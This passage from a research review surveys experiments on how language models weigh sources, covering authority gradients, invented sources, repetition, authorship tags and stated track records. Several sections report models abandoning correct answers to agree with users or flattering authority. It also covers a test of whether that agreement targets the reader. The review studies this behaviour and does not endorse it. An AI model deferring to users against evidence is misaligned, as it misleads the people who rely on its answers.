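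A hint's influence mostly grew with the rank of its named source. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% correctly without a hint. A wrong answer attributed to a first-year student lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and one attributed to a physician lowered it by 35.6. A correct answer attributed to a physician raised accuracy by 38.1 points. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found a similar gradient in three models on medical questions. No prompt stated the ranking, so the models must have learned it in training.

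Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias, but a reader who cared only about accuracy would also show a gradient. If physicians got 90% of such questions right, a physician's endorsement should raise the probability of an option from 15% to 83%. Half of the endorsements in the experiment were wrong, but the models could not have known that from the prompts. A large loss of accuracy after a physician's wrong answer therefore does not prove that the model overrates physicians.

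Comparisons with the no-hint baseline have a separate problem. On the same exam, a small Qwen model scored 25.7% without a hint, and a *wrong* hint from a first-year student raised its score by 22 points. A wrong hint supplies no medical knowledge, so the extra line must have changed something else, perhaps how the model handled the answer format. The experiment did not include an unattributed endorsement ("The answer is (B)"), which would have measured this effect. Comparisons between ranks are safer because all four endorsements have the same form.

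### Conflicting claims from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented both the facts and the sources to remove the reputations of individual outlets. Each prompt contained two tables about a fictional person, building, event or other entity, which differed in only one value. In one pair, Sarah Kim was born on 15 October 1986 according to one table and on 14 August 1987 according to the other. The model had to choose between the two values. Thirteen open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered the 7,440 pairs.

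The invented sources were government agencies ("Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), local newspapers ("Melvidra News Press"), private persons ("Matthew Chen") and social media users ("@GrantedMortal7505"). For each pair, Schuster and colleagues first measured the probability of each answer with no source information in the prompt, and then again with a source for each table. They define source preference as the change:

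source preference for A = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Many of the models strongly favoured the table in one position, whatever it contained. Schuster and colleagues therefore presented every pair in both orders, so that this position bias would not be mistaken for a source preference. The bias could still hide a source preference, because if a model nearly always picks the second table, the source can rarely change its choice. Models with more position bias tended to show weaker source preferences (a correlation of −0.4), so the measured preferences are probably too small.

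In one comparison, one table had a source and the other carried the note "No source available". All 13 models favoured the table with a source, even when that source was a random username. But the note draws attention to the missing source, which might well make a reader trust that table less. A neutral label such as "Table from file 2" would have been a better control.

When both tables had sources, every model's preferences formed a consistent order, with no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The orders agreed well across models. The combined order put government first, newspapers second, and persons and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Within a type, all models tended to favour the newspaper with the larger circulation or the user with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title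 had only weak effects.

The Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights is an invented source that appeared in no model's training data, so its own track record can't explain its influence. But when Schuster and colleagues asked the models to sort the invented names into the four source types, they were right at least 98% of the time. The names therefore still carried the reputation of their source type, even without that of a particular outlet.

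Government sources may also rank first partly because they suit the facts they report. Schuster and colleagues chose agencies to match each kind of entity, and a civil registry records birth dates itself, while a newspaper repeats them second-hand. Testing birth dates attributed to a fisheries office would show how much of the preference is for government sources in general.

The forced choice might have created preferences that the models would not otherwise express, so Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Without sources, this is the right answer because nothing in the prompt favours either table, but most models still rarely chose it. The three OLMo 2 models gave it a probability of 1% or less, and only Qwen 2.5 32B gave it more than half (59.4%). Adding sources lowered the probability of this answer in some models and raised it in others,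 although sources should make the conflict easier to settle. In 11 of 13 models, the ranking of sources was the same as before.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any tables. They compared the answers with the models' behaviour in 195 cases, covering 13 models and 15 contrasts between sources. In 139 cases, the stated preference matched the behaviour in direction but was significantly stronger. In 38, it was significantly reversed. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people when choosing between tables but called older people more credible. A model's stated opinion of a source therefore does not reliably predict how it will use that source.

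### Repetition against credibility

If a model used sources only for the information they provide, a second independent witness should strengthen a claim, but hearing the same witness twice should not. Schuster and colleagues tested this by setting one government table against a claim with extra support from social media, the weakest type of source. They measured how far, on average, the extra support moved the models' preference.

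| Support for the social media claim | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.90 |
| One table that credits two users | 6.17 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 |

All 13 models switched to the social media claim when its table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. When a single table credited two users, the models kept to the government's claim. This is nearly the reverse of what the information warrants, because a second user adds more support than a second copy from the same user. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with two experts lacked this same-user control, so the result strengthens the suspicion that much of the apparent corroboration in that experiment was repetition.

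The preference that repetition overturned may have been small. In Gemma 3 4B, the government led social media by only 3.4 points without repetition, while the effect of repetition was 33.2 points. A ranking can be consistent across thousands of prompts and still be too weak to matter when the prompt contains a stronger cue. Source labels still had some influence, since repetition had an even larger effect when neither claim had a source.

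An instruction to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the repetition effect, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, using only newspapers and people as sources. They then tested it on government and social media sources, with a prompt that asked it to consider credibility. The repetition effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, while government's lead over social media grew from 3.4 points to 9.1. A model can therefore learn to discount repeated text and remain sensitive to sources.

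### Fit between source and content

Reliability depends on the subject as well as the speaker. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, even though he was an individual and *Pravda* was an institution. A model that uses source names as evidence of reliability should give the same source more weight on some subjects than on others.

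Khan and colleagues gave twelve models pairs of research papers, news stories or product offers that had the same meaning but different attached sources, and asked which was better. When picking papers for a seminar, the models chose the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the topic was medicine, but in only 19% when it was computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. A fixed preference for a name can't explain these differences.

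The fit was imperfect, since *Symmetry*, a journal of physics and mathematics, ranked above a specialist conference on machine translation for papers in computational linguistics. The task also encouraged the models to rely on names. For news, they had to pick the story with higher journalistic standards, and when two stories have the same content, they can judge only by the outlet.

Source names can affect a model's choice between real articles, even though the content can also influence that choice. Khan and colleagues took 3,855 news events from the website AllSides, each with an article from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and had models select one article per event. Revealing the outlets substantially changed the selections, as did swapping the outlets' labels between articles. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, even when those labels were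 attached to right-leaning articles. Telling the models not to be biased had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

Ruijia Guan reversed a preference between sources by changing the vocabulary of a statement. Study 1 of *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* used impressive-sounding but meaningless statements in New Age language, attributed either to a scientist or to a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study had rated these statements more credible when they came from the scientist (4.34 versus 3.69 on a seven-point scale). Six models rated the same statements, once as themselves and once in the role of individual participants from that study, which gave twelve comparisons. The spiritual leader was more credible in ten of these, and neither source was more credible in the other two.

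Guan then wrote equally empty statements with the same sentence structure but physics vocabulary. The scientist was now rated higher in ten of the twelve comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5, answering as itself, had rated the spiritual leader 1.02 points higher on the original statements, but rated the scientist 0.97 points higher on the new ones. Most of the change came from the spiritual leader's ratings, which fell in all twelve comparisons, by as much as 4.60 points. The scientist's ratings rose in ten, by at most 0.89 points.

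Guan concludes that credibility in these models depends on how well the source's role fits the content. The results rule out a constant bonus for scientists, but it is unclear what the models were rating. The statements were meaningless, so their accuracy could not be estimated. A high score might mean only that the statement sounded like something a person in that role would say, much as DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement on Taiwan by whether it suited a Chinese author. Each vocabulary also had only two statements, enough to show that the reversal occurs but not how widely.

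### Different names for one outlet

An outlet may appear in a prompt under its name, its web address or its social media handle. If a model responds to who the source is, it should respond the same way to all three, provided it recognises them. Khan and colleagues found that many models ranked outlets similarly under different names, with some large exceptions. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its handle @apfactcheck and 51% under its X account's address.

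The organisation was the same in every case, which suggests that the model did not connect the label with the organisation's reputation. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit the opposite error by using a name that resembles a trusted one. They also suggest that the gap may instead arise because a model expects lower standards from an outlet's social media posts than from its articles. In that case the model has recognised the outlet and is making a reasonable distinction.

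Replacing names with credentials shows more directly whether models draw sensible conclusions about a source. Khan and colleagues described outlets only by follower count or age, and journals only by their h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite them. Models consistently preferred a higher h5-index. But they often treated "established in" a given year differently from the equivalent number of years. Both wordings give the same information, so the models' responses to age can't come entirely from an estimate of reliability. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour sources with fewer followers, but it favoured those with more when choosing between stories.

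### Misjudged reliability and unused judgement

A model that trusts a poor source too much may misjudge the source, or it may judge the source correctly but fail to apply that judgment. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates these failures. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a real news site gave a certain answer and asked it to answer again. The site's answer was the true value multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, which they measured with a composite of existing ratings.

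The models hardly distinguished reliable sites from unreliable ones. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the model's revision was about 0.03, compared with 0.07 for popularity. Revisions were measured in each question's own units, so differences between questions could mask a real effect in these correlations. To avoid that problem, Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared pairs of trials with the same question and multiplier, and found that the more reliable site produced the larger revision only 51% to 52% of the time. Larger and newer models were better at telling whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

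To find out why, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site's reliability before revising their answers. These ratings correlated with the external ones at 0.41, so they were informative but often wrong. The revisions correlated at only 0.089 with the external ratings, but at 0.46 with the models' own ratings. The models therefore used their own ratings only partly, since full use would have brought the second correlation closer to 1.

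The 0.46 figure probably overstates how far models use such judgements when nobody asks for them. A model that has just written down a rating may adjust its answer to match. The rating may also reflect the claim rather than the source's name. If an answer looks absurd, the model could rate its source low and revise its own answer little, so ratings and revisions would correlate even if the name had no influence.

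The models might also have doubted that the site had made the claim, since they had only the user's word for it. Ashkinaze and colleagues repeated the test with two models. In one version they stated that a web search had verified the attribution, and in another they presented the claim as a retrieved snippet. The results were similar. They acknowledge that using a single reliability score per site for all subjects is a limitation, because a site can be reliable on medicines but not on films. They used only news sites to reduce this problem.

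These near-zero effects seem to conflict with the strong preferences in the other experiments. One likely reason is that Khan and colleagues used texts with the same meaning, and Schuster and colleagues used equally plausible invented information, so the models had almost nothing but the source to base a choice on. In Learn2Discern, the model had already given its own answer and could check the claim against what it knew. Differences between news sites may also have less effect than the difference between a registry and a random username.

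### Human and machine authors of retrieved text

When a retrieval system gives a model documents to answer from, the type of author can serve as a source label. In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave six older models two passages with conflicting answers, one from the user and one from a database. A wrong answer from the user misled the models more often than one from the database, in extreme cases about three times as often. Despite the title, this doesn't compare human and machine authorship. The database passage was labelled "CONTEXT", while the user's passage appeared beside the question, after a request to read it. Swapping the order of the passages made little difference, but the labels and the request could still explain the difference between user and database answers.

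Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) compared human and machine authorship in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*. They tagged each retrieved document "Human" or "LLM" and measured whether Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 cited the one document that contained the answer. To separate the effect of the tag from that of the writing, they ran a version in which people had written every document and only the tags varied. When the relevant document was tagged "Human" and the others "LLM", 57.4% of Llama 3's citations were correct, compared with 45.7% when the tags were reversed. For GPT-4, the figures were 69.1% and 65.8%.

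Since the text was the same, the tags must have caused the difference. They affected the models' citations more than the accuracy of their answers, which was about the same under both arrangements. This too is compatible with a judgement of reliability, since a careful reader might cite a human author rather than a language model that could have invented its facts.

### The screening-off test

In probability theory, one fact screens off another if, once we know the first, the second gives no further information about the question. A broken thermometer that reads −5 may make us expect a cold day, but not once we have looked up the temperature elsewhere and found that it is 20. In the comparison between a professor and a dog with equal records, the stated accuracy should likewise screen off the name if the model treats that accuracy as true, unless the source's identity matters apart from its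 reliability.

The test needs at least two names, each combined with several declared accuracies. Neither Schuster and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues declared how often their sources were right, so their experiments cannot serve as screening-off tests. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but tended to delegate predictions to the algorithm even when the prompt showed that the human had performed better. The models seem to have given the label more weight than the evidence, though it is unclear how far they took that evidence as a guide to future performance.

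Disbelief can make the test fail even if the model reasons correctly. Suppose the model's prior opinion of professors carries the same weight as a record of ten questions with nine answered correctly, and its opinion of dogs carries the same weight as ten questions answered at chance, or 2.5 correct. The prompt then states that the source got 7 of 10 earlier questions right. Combining this record with the prior gives the professor 16 out of 20, or 80%, and the dog 9.5 out of 20, or 47.5%. On a question with four options, the benchmark shifts are 2.48 for the professor and 1.00 for the dog. The shifts still differ by almost 1.5 log-odds units, although the model used only its estimates of accuracy.

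Varying the length of the stated record can help show whether the gap comes from assumed reliability or from identity. If the source was right on 700 of 1,000 questions, the same calculation gives 70.2% for the professor and 69.6% for the dog, and the gap between the shifts shrinks to 0.03. A gap due to identity would not be expected to shrink. The test also requires the model to respond to the stated record, and Gemma barely responded to stated accuracy in Guo and colleagues' experiment with a predictor.

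| Response to a higher declared accuracy | Gap between names at equal declared accuracy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger shift | None | Reliability screens off the name |
| Larger shift | Shrinks as the stated record grows | The model combines the record with the name's reputation |
| Larger shift | Stays the same as the record grows | The name matters beyond reliability, or the model ignores the record's length |
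| No change | Any | The model ignores the declaration, so the test is uninformative |

A more direct check is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, to estimate the probability that the source will be right on the next question. The experimenter can then compare sources with equal expected accuracy rather than equal declared accuracy. But the reversals that Schuster and colleagues found, and the partly unused ratings in Learn2Discern, show that a model's stated estimate may differ from the one it uses when answering. Agreement between this check and the record-length test would be more convincing than either result alone.

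A stated accuracy of 70% is easier to believe when the source is invented, because the model has learned little about the source that could conflict with it. The experimenter can also assign high and low accuracies to the same invented names at random, which is impossible with a real source such as Reuters. However, invented names usually still carry associations. "Civil Registry" has the reputation of registries, and "Matthew Chen" suggests a gender and an ancestry.

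Invented sources also leave out much of what the identity claim is about. If a model is especially deferential to a famous newspaper, its own developer or professors as a class, a test with two unknown villagers will not detect that. Detecting it requires real names with their reputations attached. An experiment can use invented names to establish that the model accepts and applies a declared accuracy, and real names at the same declared accuracies to see whether any difference remains.

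## Learning about a source from the prompt

A model can learn a source's reputation in training, or form a view of the source while reading the prompt, through in-context learning. A single answer isn't enough to tell which of these influenced it. In-context learning can resemble an existing attitude toward the source in two ways. If the prompt contains examples in which one name goes with right answers, the model may start to follow that name. If it contains just one claim, the model may take the claim as evidence and revise its answer, as it would for a claim from almost anyone. Both can happen without a prior opinion of the source, and neither creates an opinion that lasts beyond the conversation, because the model's weights don't change.

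### Two forecasters with different records

Study 3 of *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* tests learning from examples with a twenty-week log of river forecasts by Oren and Teo, two forecasters in a village called Harrow. Each week both answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the ford will be too deep to cross on foot, and the log records their answers and the outcome. One forecaster is right in 18 weeks and the other in 10, which is no better than guessing. The model then rates from 0 to 100 how likely a new claim is to be true. Either the stronger forecaster, the weaker one or nobody endorses the claim.

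Oren has the better record as often as Teo does, which separates the effect of the record from the effect of the name. Suppose a good record adds 25 points to the model's rating and the name Oren adds 4. The stronger forecaster then leads by 29 points when he is Oren and by 21 when he is Teo. The average of the two leads, 25, is the effect of the record, and half the difference between them, 4, is the effect of the name. If only the name affected the rating, the leads would be 4 and −4, which average to zero.

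All six models rated new river forecasts higher when the stronger forecaster made them, by between 15.5 points (Llama 3.3 70B) and 41.1 points (Qwen3.5 27B). If a forecast starts with a 50% chance of being true, Bayes' rule raises that to 90% when someone who is right 90% of the time endorses it, and leaves it at 50% when the endorser is right half the time. The ratings should therefore differ by 40 points, or slightly less for a cautious reader who has seen only twenty weeks of the record. By this standard, Llama used the record too little, although all six models nearly always picked the stronger forecaster when asked whom to consult.

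### How far a record reaches

Guan also asked about eight village events, each with two possible explanations, one natural and one spiritual. For example, a summer fever comes either from the goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. The table shows the stronger forecaster's lead over the weaker one, in points.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural causes, as a resident | Spiritual causes, as a resident |
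|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

Five models applied the forecasters' track record to claims about natural causes, but hardly at all to claims about spiritual ones. A floor effect could explain only part of this difference. The models rated the spiritual claims at only 0 to 7 points when nobody endorsed them, but Haiku started at 3.7, and if it had treated the stronger forecaster as 90% reliable about spirits too, his endorsement should have raised its rating to about 26. Qwen started at 0.0, where even a trusted endorsement can raise the rating very little.

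To remove the floor, Guan told the models that they had lived all their lives in a Harrow where everyone knows that spirits exist. Unendorsed spiritual claims now received between 26 and 63 points. The record still had much less effect for spiritual causes than for natural ones in Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, and somewhat less in DeepSeek. In Qwen the difference disappeared, so a floor effect probably explains its earlier result. The check used only one response per prompt. It also changed both the imagined world and the character the model was playing, so a model may have answered as a believer would.

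The stronger forecaster's account of his method also mattered. With the same log, his lead on natural causes was about 5 to 18 points smaller when he said that a river spirit guided him than when he said that he read a marked post in the water. In two models, his lead shrank at least as much when he credited intuition, so part of the drop may come from his having no method that anyone could check. Sonnet, answering as a resident, gave him a lead of 20.8 points on *spiritual* causes when he credited the spirit, compared with 2.0 when he credited the post. These models seem to treat the same record as evidence of different things depending on the stated method, which a simple preference for the better forecaster would not predict.

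DeepSeek is a partial exception. The river forecaster's record gave him a 31.5-point lead on real-world religious claims, such as the claim that God answers prayer. He and his record exist only in the prompt, even though a preference that broad looks like a general attitude to the person.

### Records that go unused

A record can also have almost no effect. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a mathematics or programming problem, two peers' answers to it, and the same peers' answers to five earlier problems. The peers were other models, one always right and the other always wrong. Unlike the Harrow log, the history did not mark which answers were right, so the model had to work that out.

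Zhou and colleagues trained two models with about 3 billion parameters on this task, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. At test time they switched the peers' roles in the current round, so that the peer with the perfect history was now wrong. A model that relied on the history should have done much worse. But when the peers showed their reasoning, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% in mathematics, and it rose from 86.5% to 89.2% in programming. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy changed even less in mathematics. The models were mainly responding to the peers' reasoning in the current round, but without the role switch their high accuracy could have been mistaken for trust in a peer with a good record.

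The models had learned to rely on their peers, but not which peer to rely on. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell below 15% if the model was given only their answers, and below 50% if it was also given their reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first saw only the history and wrote a profile of each peer's reliability, then answered the current question using the profiles instead of the history. Under this method, switching the roles of the reliable and unreliable peers caused large losses, including more than 40% for Gemini 3 Flash. The way a prompt presents a record can therefore determine whether a model uses it. Researchers who find that a record has no effect should first check that the model can identify which source was right more often.

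### One claim as evidence

Shapira and colleagues studied the other way, updating on a single claim. They put questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two OpenAI models (the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6). For each question a model answered correctly, they added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible.

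An opinion changed more answers when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but fewer than when it came from an expert, a reference work or several agreeing sources. Models also adopted a source's answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and an outside source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer switched more often to the option endorsed by the source they had reason to trust. Shapira and colleagues swapped which source endorsed which option, so the appeal of a particular option can't explain this result.

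The user's opinion may have had more influence than the third party's because it was better evidence. The user gave an opinion first-hand ("I believe the answer is ..."), while the third party's came as hearsay ("I asked someone else, and they said ..."). Even a listener with no wish to please the user might give hearsay less weight.

A model might also agree with users because they will read the reply. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. The models had understood the instruction, because they used it correctly in a points game where one choice earned points only if the user saw the reply. This is good evidence against flattery aimed at a particular reader, but weaker evidence against a trained habit of agreeing, which could persist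 even when the user won't see the answer. Both versions of the instruction also said that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have reduced any attempt to win approval.

Models that deferred more to users were also more open to correction. When half of the added claims were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and a credible source's in 27%, while Sonnet 5 did so in 78% and 98%. Both models followed the credible source more often than the user, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between the two models. System prompts that warned only against agreeing with the user also made models less willing to follow credible sources. Someone who compared models only by their deference to users might therefore mistake a general reluctance to change answers for an ability to judge sources.

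Atwell and colleagues compared an outsider's opinion with the user's, which shows how much of the effect is specific to the user. The table gives the shifts in the log-odds of the predicted outcome.

| Model | Shift from an outsider's opinion | Further shift when it is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
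| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In GPT-4o mini, most of the effect comes from including any opinion in the prompt, but in the two small Llama models almost all of it depends on the opinion being the user's. Updating on an unspecified person's claim can't explain that dependence. The split is not very stable. When Atwell and colleagues asked for each estimate five times, the smallest model's figures were 0.17 and 0.35.

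They also compared each answer with the probability that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates. When the user's opinion pushed models up, those already above this benchmark moved further from it, while those below it usually moved closer. The first result is true by definition, since moving up from a point above the benchmark always increases the error. The benchmark also includes only the other evidence in the prompt, so it gives the user's opinion no weight. It can measure how far an opinion moves a model from the probability implied by its own estimates, but not whether the opinion deserved some weight.

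### Shared weights

If deference to users is a kind of updating, the two should depend on some of the same parts of a model. Shapira and colleagues tested this by removing individual weights from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They first collected 512 cases per model in which a user's unsupported claim or doubt had made the model give up a correct answer. For each weight w they estimated how much harder the model would find it to produce those replies if w were set to zero. The estimate is

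−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

where ℓ is the loss, the negative log-probability of the reply. They excluded weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero, out of several billion.

In Llama, removing the selected weights lowered the rate at which users changed its answers on new questions from 57.4% to 37.5%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had no such effect. The removal also weakened the models' responses to claims from outside sources, although no such claims were used to select the weights. The figures below are log-odds shifts towards the endorsed answer before and after the removal.

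| Model and claim | From the user | From a reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong claim | 5.59 → 3.63 | 6.49 → 3.88 |
| Llama, right claim | 5.91 → 2.95 | 6.14 → 2.86 |
| Qwen, wrong claim | 16.37 → 9.42 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Qwen, right claim | 19.06 → 13.29 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

The gap between the two columns measures how much the model distinguishes the reliable source from the user. In Qwen, this gap fell from 8.6 to 6.5 for wrong claims and from 5.8 to 5.4 for right ones, a much smaller drop than in the shifts themselves. In Llama, the gap was already small and nearly vanished. So at least in Qwen, much of the distinction between sources seems to lie outside the removed weights, which mainly support a general tendency to shift towards claims.

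Shapira and colleagues also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About 30% of the weights chosen in Qwen and 39% in Llama matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave overlaps of 70% in Qwen and 85% in Llama, while a selection based on plain factual recall gave about 1%. The two behaviours therefore share some weights but are not identical.

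Shapira and colleagues think these results support their view that deference to users is a form of updating, but another interpretation fits the pruning results about as well. Claims from users and from sources both state or dispute an option in nearly the same words, so the shared weights might detect any asserted answer, whatever its value as evidence. Testing the pruned models with a placebo cue would help distinguish the two interpretations. Pruning also had no consistent effect on other forms of sycophancy, such as excessive praise for a user's work, so the updating explanation may apply only to disputes about facts.

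In one of the study's controls, the models had to sort film reviews or news articles under arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", whose meanings they could learn only from examples in the prompt. After the removal, Llama's accuracy on reviews went from 90% to 88% and Qwen's from 62% to 68%. The models could therefore still learn from examples, even though the removal had greatly weakened their updating on claims. The test had only 100 items per task, so it could have missed small losses, and nobody has yet tested a pruned model on a source's track record.

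### Claims weighed against examples

Many prompts contain both a claim and examples that bear on it. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measured how models combine the two. They asked models for the next number in a series drawn at random around an unknown mean, with a standard deviation of 60. Some prompts also described the mean, for instance as drawn from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30.

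The value of such a description can be counted in examples. Precision is one over the squared standard deviation, so this description is as precise as 60²/30², or 4, of the listed numbers. If a description with mean m is worth c numbers, and the prompt lists n numbers with average a, the best prediction is

(c × m + n × a) / (c + n)

With two numbers that average 570, the estimate is (4 × 510 + 2 × 570)/6, or 530. A description with a standard deviation of 10 carries as much weight as 36 numbers.

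When models answered without reasoning first, none got a third of the possible benefit from the most precise description. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B got nearly all of it. They also relied less on the same description when the prompt overstated its standard deviation, so they were using the stated precision as well as the mean.

In another test, the prompt said that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, and one in ten descriptions was wrong. This warning cut the ideal value of the most precise description from about 35 examples to 5. Nearly all of the remaining value came from checking the description against the listed numbers. A predictor that stayed 90% confident in the description regardless of the numbers would gain only 0.3 examples' worth. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched the ideal with reasoning, but gained about 1 example's worth without it.

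These prompts name no source, so they can't show whether a model prefers one. They show that some current models can apply a stated reliability almost exactly when the task is simple and the models can reason. The small models in the experiment with the dog and the professor also reasoned but barely used the stated accuracy, so reasoning isn't enough. Still, Shapira and colleagues told their models to return only an option letter, and the same models might weigh sources more carefully if asked to work through the question.

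### Trust learned in the weights

Fine-tuning can also teach a model which sources to trust, and the model retains this after the examples are gone. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed this early on in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023). They fine-tuned models on definitions that said which famous person a made-up name stood for, each marked with one of two random strings. Definitions marked with one string agreed with the question-and-answer pairs in the training data, while those marked with the other did not. In a second round of fine-tuning, on new definitions, the models learned more from those with the reliable string. The string had no meaning before the experiment, so the models must have learned to trust it in the first round.

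Trust stored in the weights can be out of date. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong trained small transformers from scratch on a regression task in which descriptions were relevant 90% of the time. Without examples in the prompt to check the descriptions against, the networks gave them a weight of about 0.88, even in a test where every description was relevant. They got only 60% of the possible benefit. Someone who saw only the test might conclude that the networks had misjudged the descriptions, when they were applying a rate learned in training.

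Training can also change trust in unintended ways. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to give its own most Bayes-consistent estimates whether or not anyone had stated an opinion. The gap between the user's influence and an outsider's fell from 1.16 to 0.12 log-odds units, largely because the outsider's influence rose from about zero to 0.66.

### Altering the record

An experimenter can test whether a model learned its attitude toward a source from the prompt or already had it by keeping the question and the endorsement fixed and changing the source's record in the prompt.

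| Change | If the model learned from the record | If it brought a preference for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the names | The preference moves to the other name | It stays with the same name |
| Shuffle the record | The preference disappears | It stays |
| Reverse the record | The model moves away from what the source says | It still moves towards it |
| Remove the record | The preference disappears | It stays |
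| Ask about an unrelated task | The preference usually weakens | It stays, if the preference is general |

Many models will give results between the two columns. If a swap only reduces the preference for a name, both the record and the name have an effect, and the calculation with Oren and Teo gives the size of each effect.

A good shuffle changes who was right and leaves everything else in the record intact. In the Harrow log, the experimenter could toss a coin each week to decide which villager's name goes on which forecast. Each villager would then be right in about 14 of the 20 weeks, and the log would still contain the same information about the river. The experimenter should keep only shuffles in which both villagers are right equally often. Any remaining preference for one villager might come from the name or from the villager's place in the table.

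Reversing a record is different from swapping two names. If every forecast by the stronger villager became its opposite, he would be right in only 2 of 20 weeks. On a yes-or-no question, such a forecaster is as informative as one who is right in 18, and his endorsement should lower a claim's log-odds by about 2.2. A model that ignores him treats him as unreliable but not as reliably wrong. A model that still follows him may favor him whatever his record, or it may follow any endorsement, as Guo and colleagues' models did with a predictor that was never right. Distinguishing these two explanations requires a placebo cue. The role switch by Zhou and colleagues is close to a swap, since it pairs each current answer with the other peer's history.

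Removing the log matters most for real names. Without a log, a model should trust two invented villagers equally, but it will trust Reuters and a gossip site differently because it learned their reputations before the prompt. That difference is the baseline for measuring what the model learns from the log. Guan swapped the names and tested several unrelated kinds of claim, but every prompt contained an intact log, so the study has no such baseline.

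Transfer to an unrelated task is the hardest outcome to interpret because it shows how widely the model applies its opinion of a source, not where the opinion came from. DeepSeek learned to trust the river forecaster from the prompt and still applied that trust to religious questions. A reputation from training can be narrow, as with the medical journal that models preferred for papers on medicine but not on computer vision. If a preference carries over, the experimenter should repeat the unrelated question in a new conversation without the record, because in-context learning can't explain a preference that appears there too.

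## Pressure to stay consistent with an earlier answer

In most conversations, the model is itself a source, and nobody states how reliable it is. Its earlier replies stay in the prompt, and when a user asks it to reconsider one, it sometimes keeps its answer despite good evidence against it. This is only weak evidence of a provenance effect, in which the model gives its own statements more weight than those from other sources, because a model whose knowledge hasn't changed will usually answer the same question the same way. Even if the model keeps its answer more often than its knowledge would predict, there are at least three possible reasons.

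A model may keep to an earlier answer because the conversation presents it as the model's prior commitment, whoever wrote it. It may also do so because it recognises the text as its own, or because the answer, like any text in the prompt, is easy to copy. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to vary who wrote the answer separately from who appears to have written it.

| Explanation | The model's own text, shown as the user's | Another author's text, shown as the model's |
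|---|---|---|
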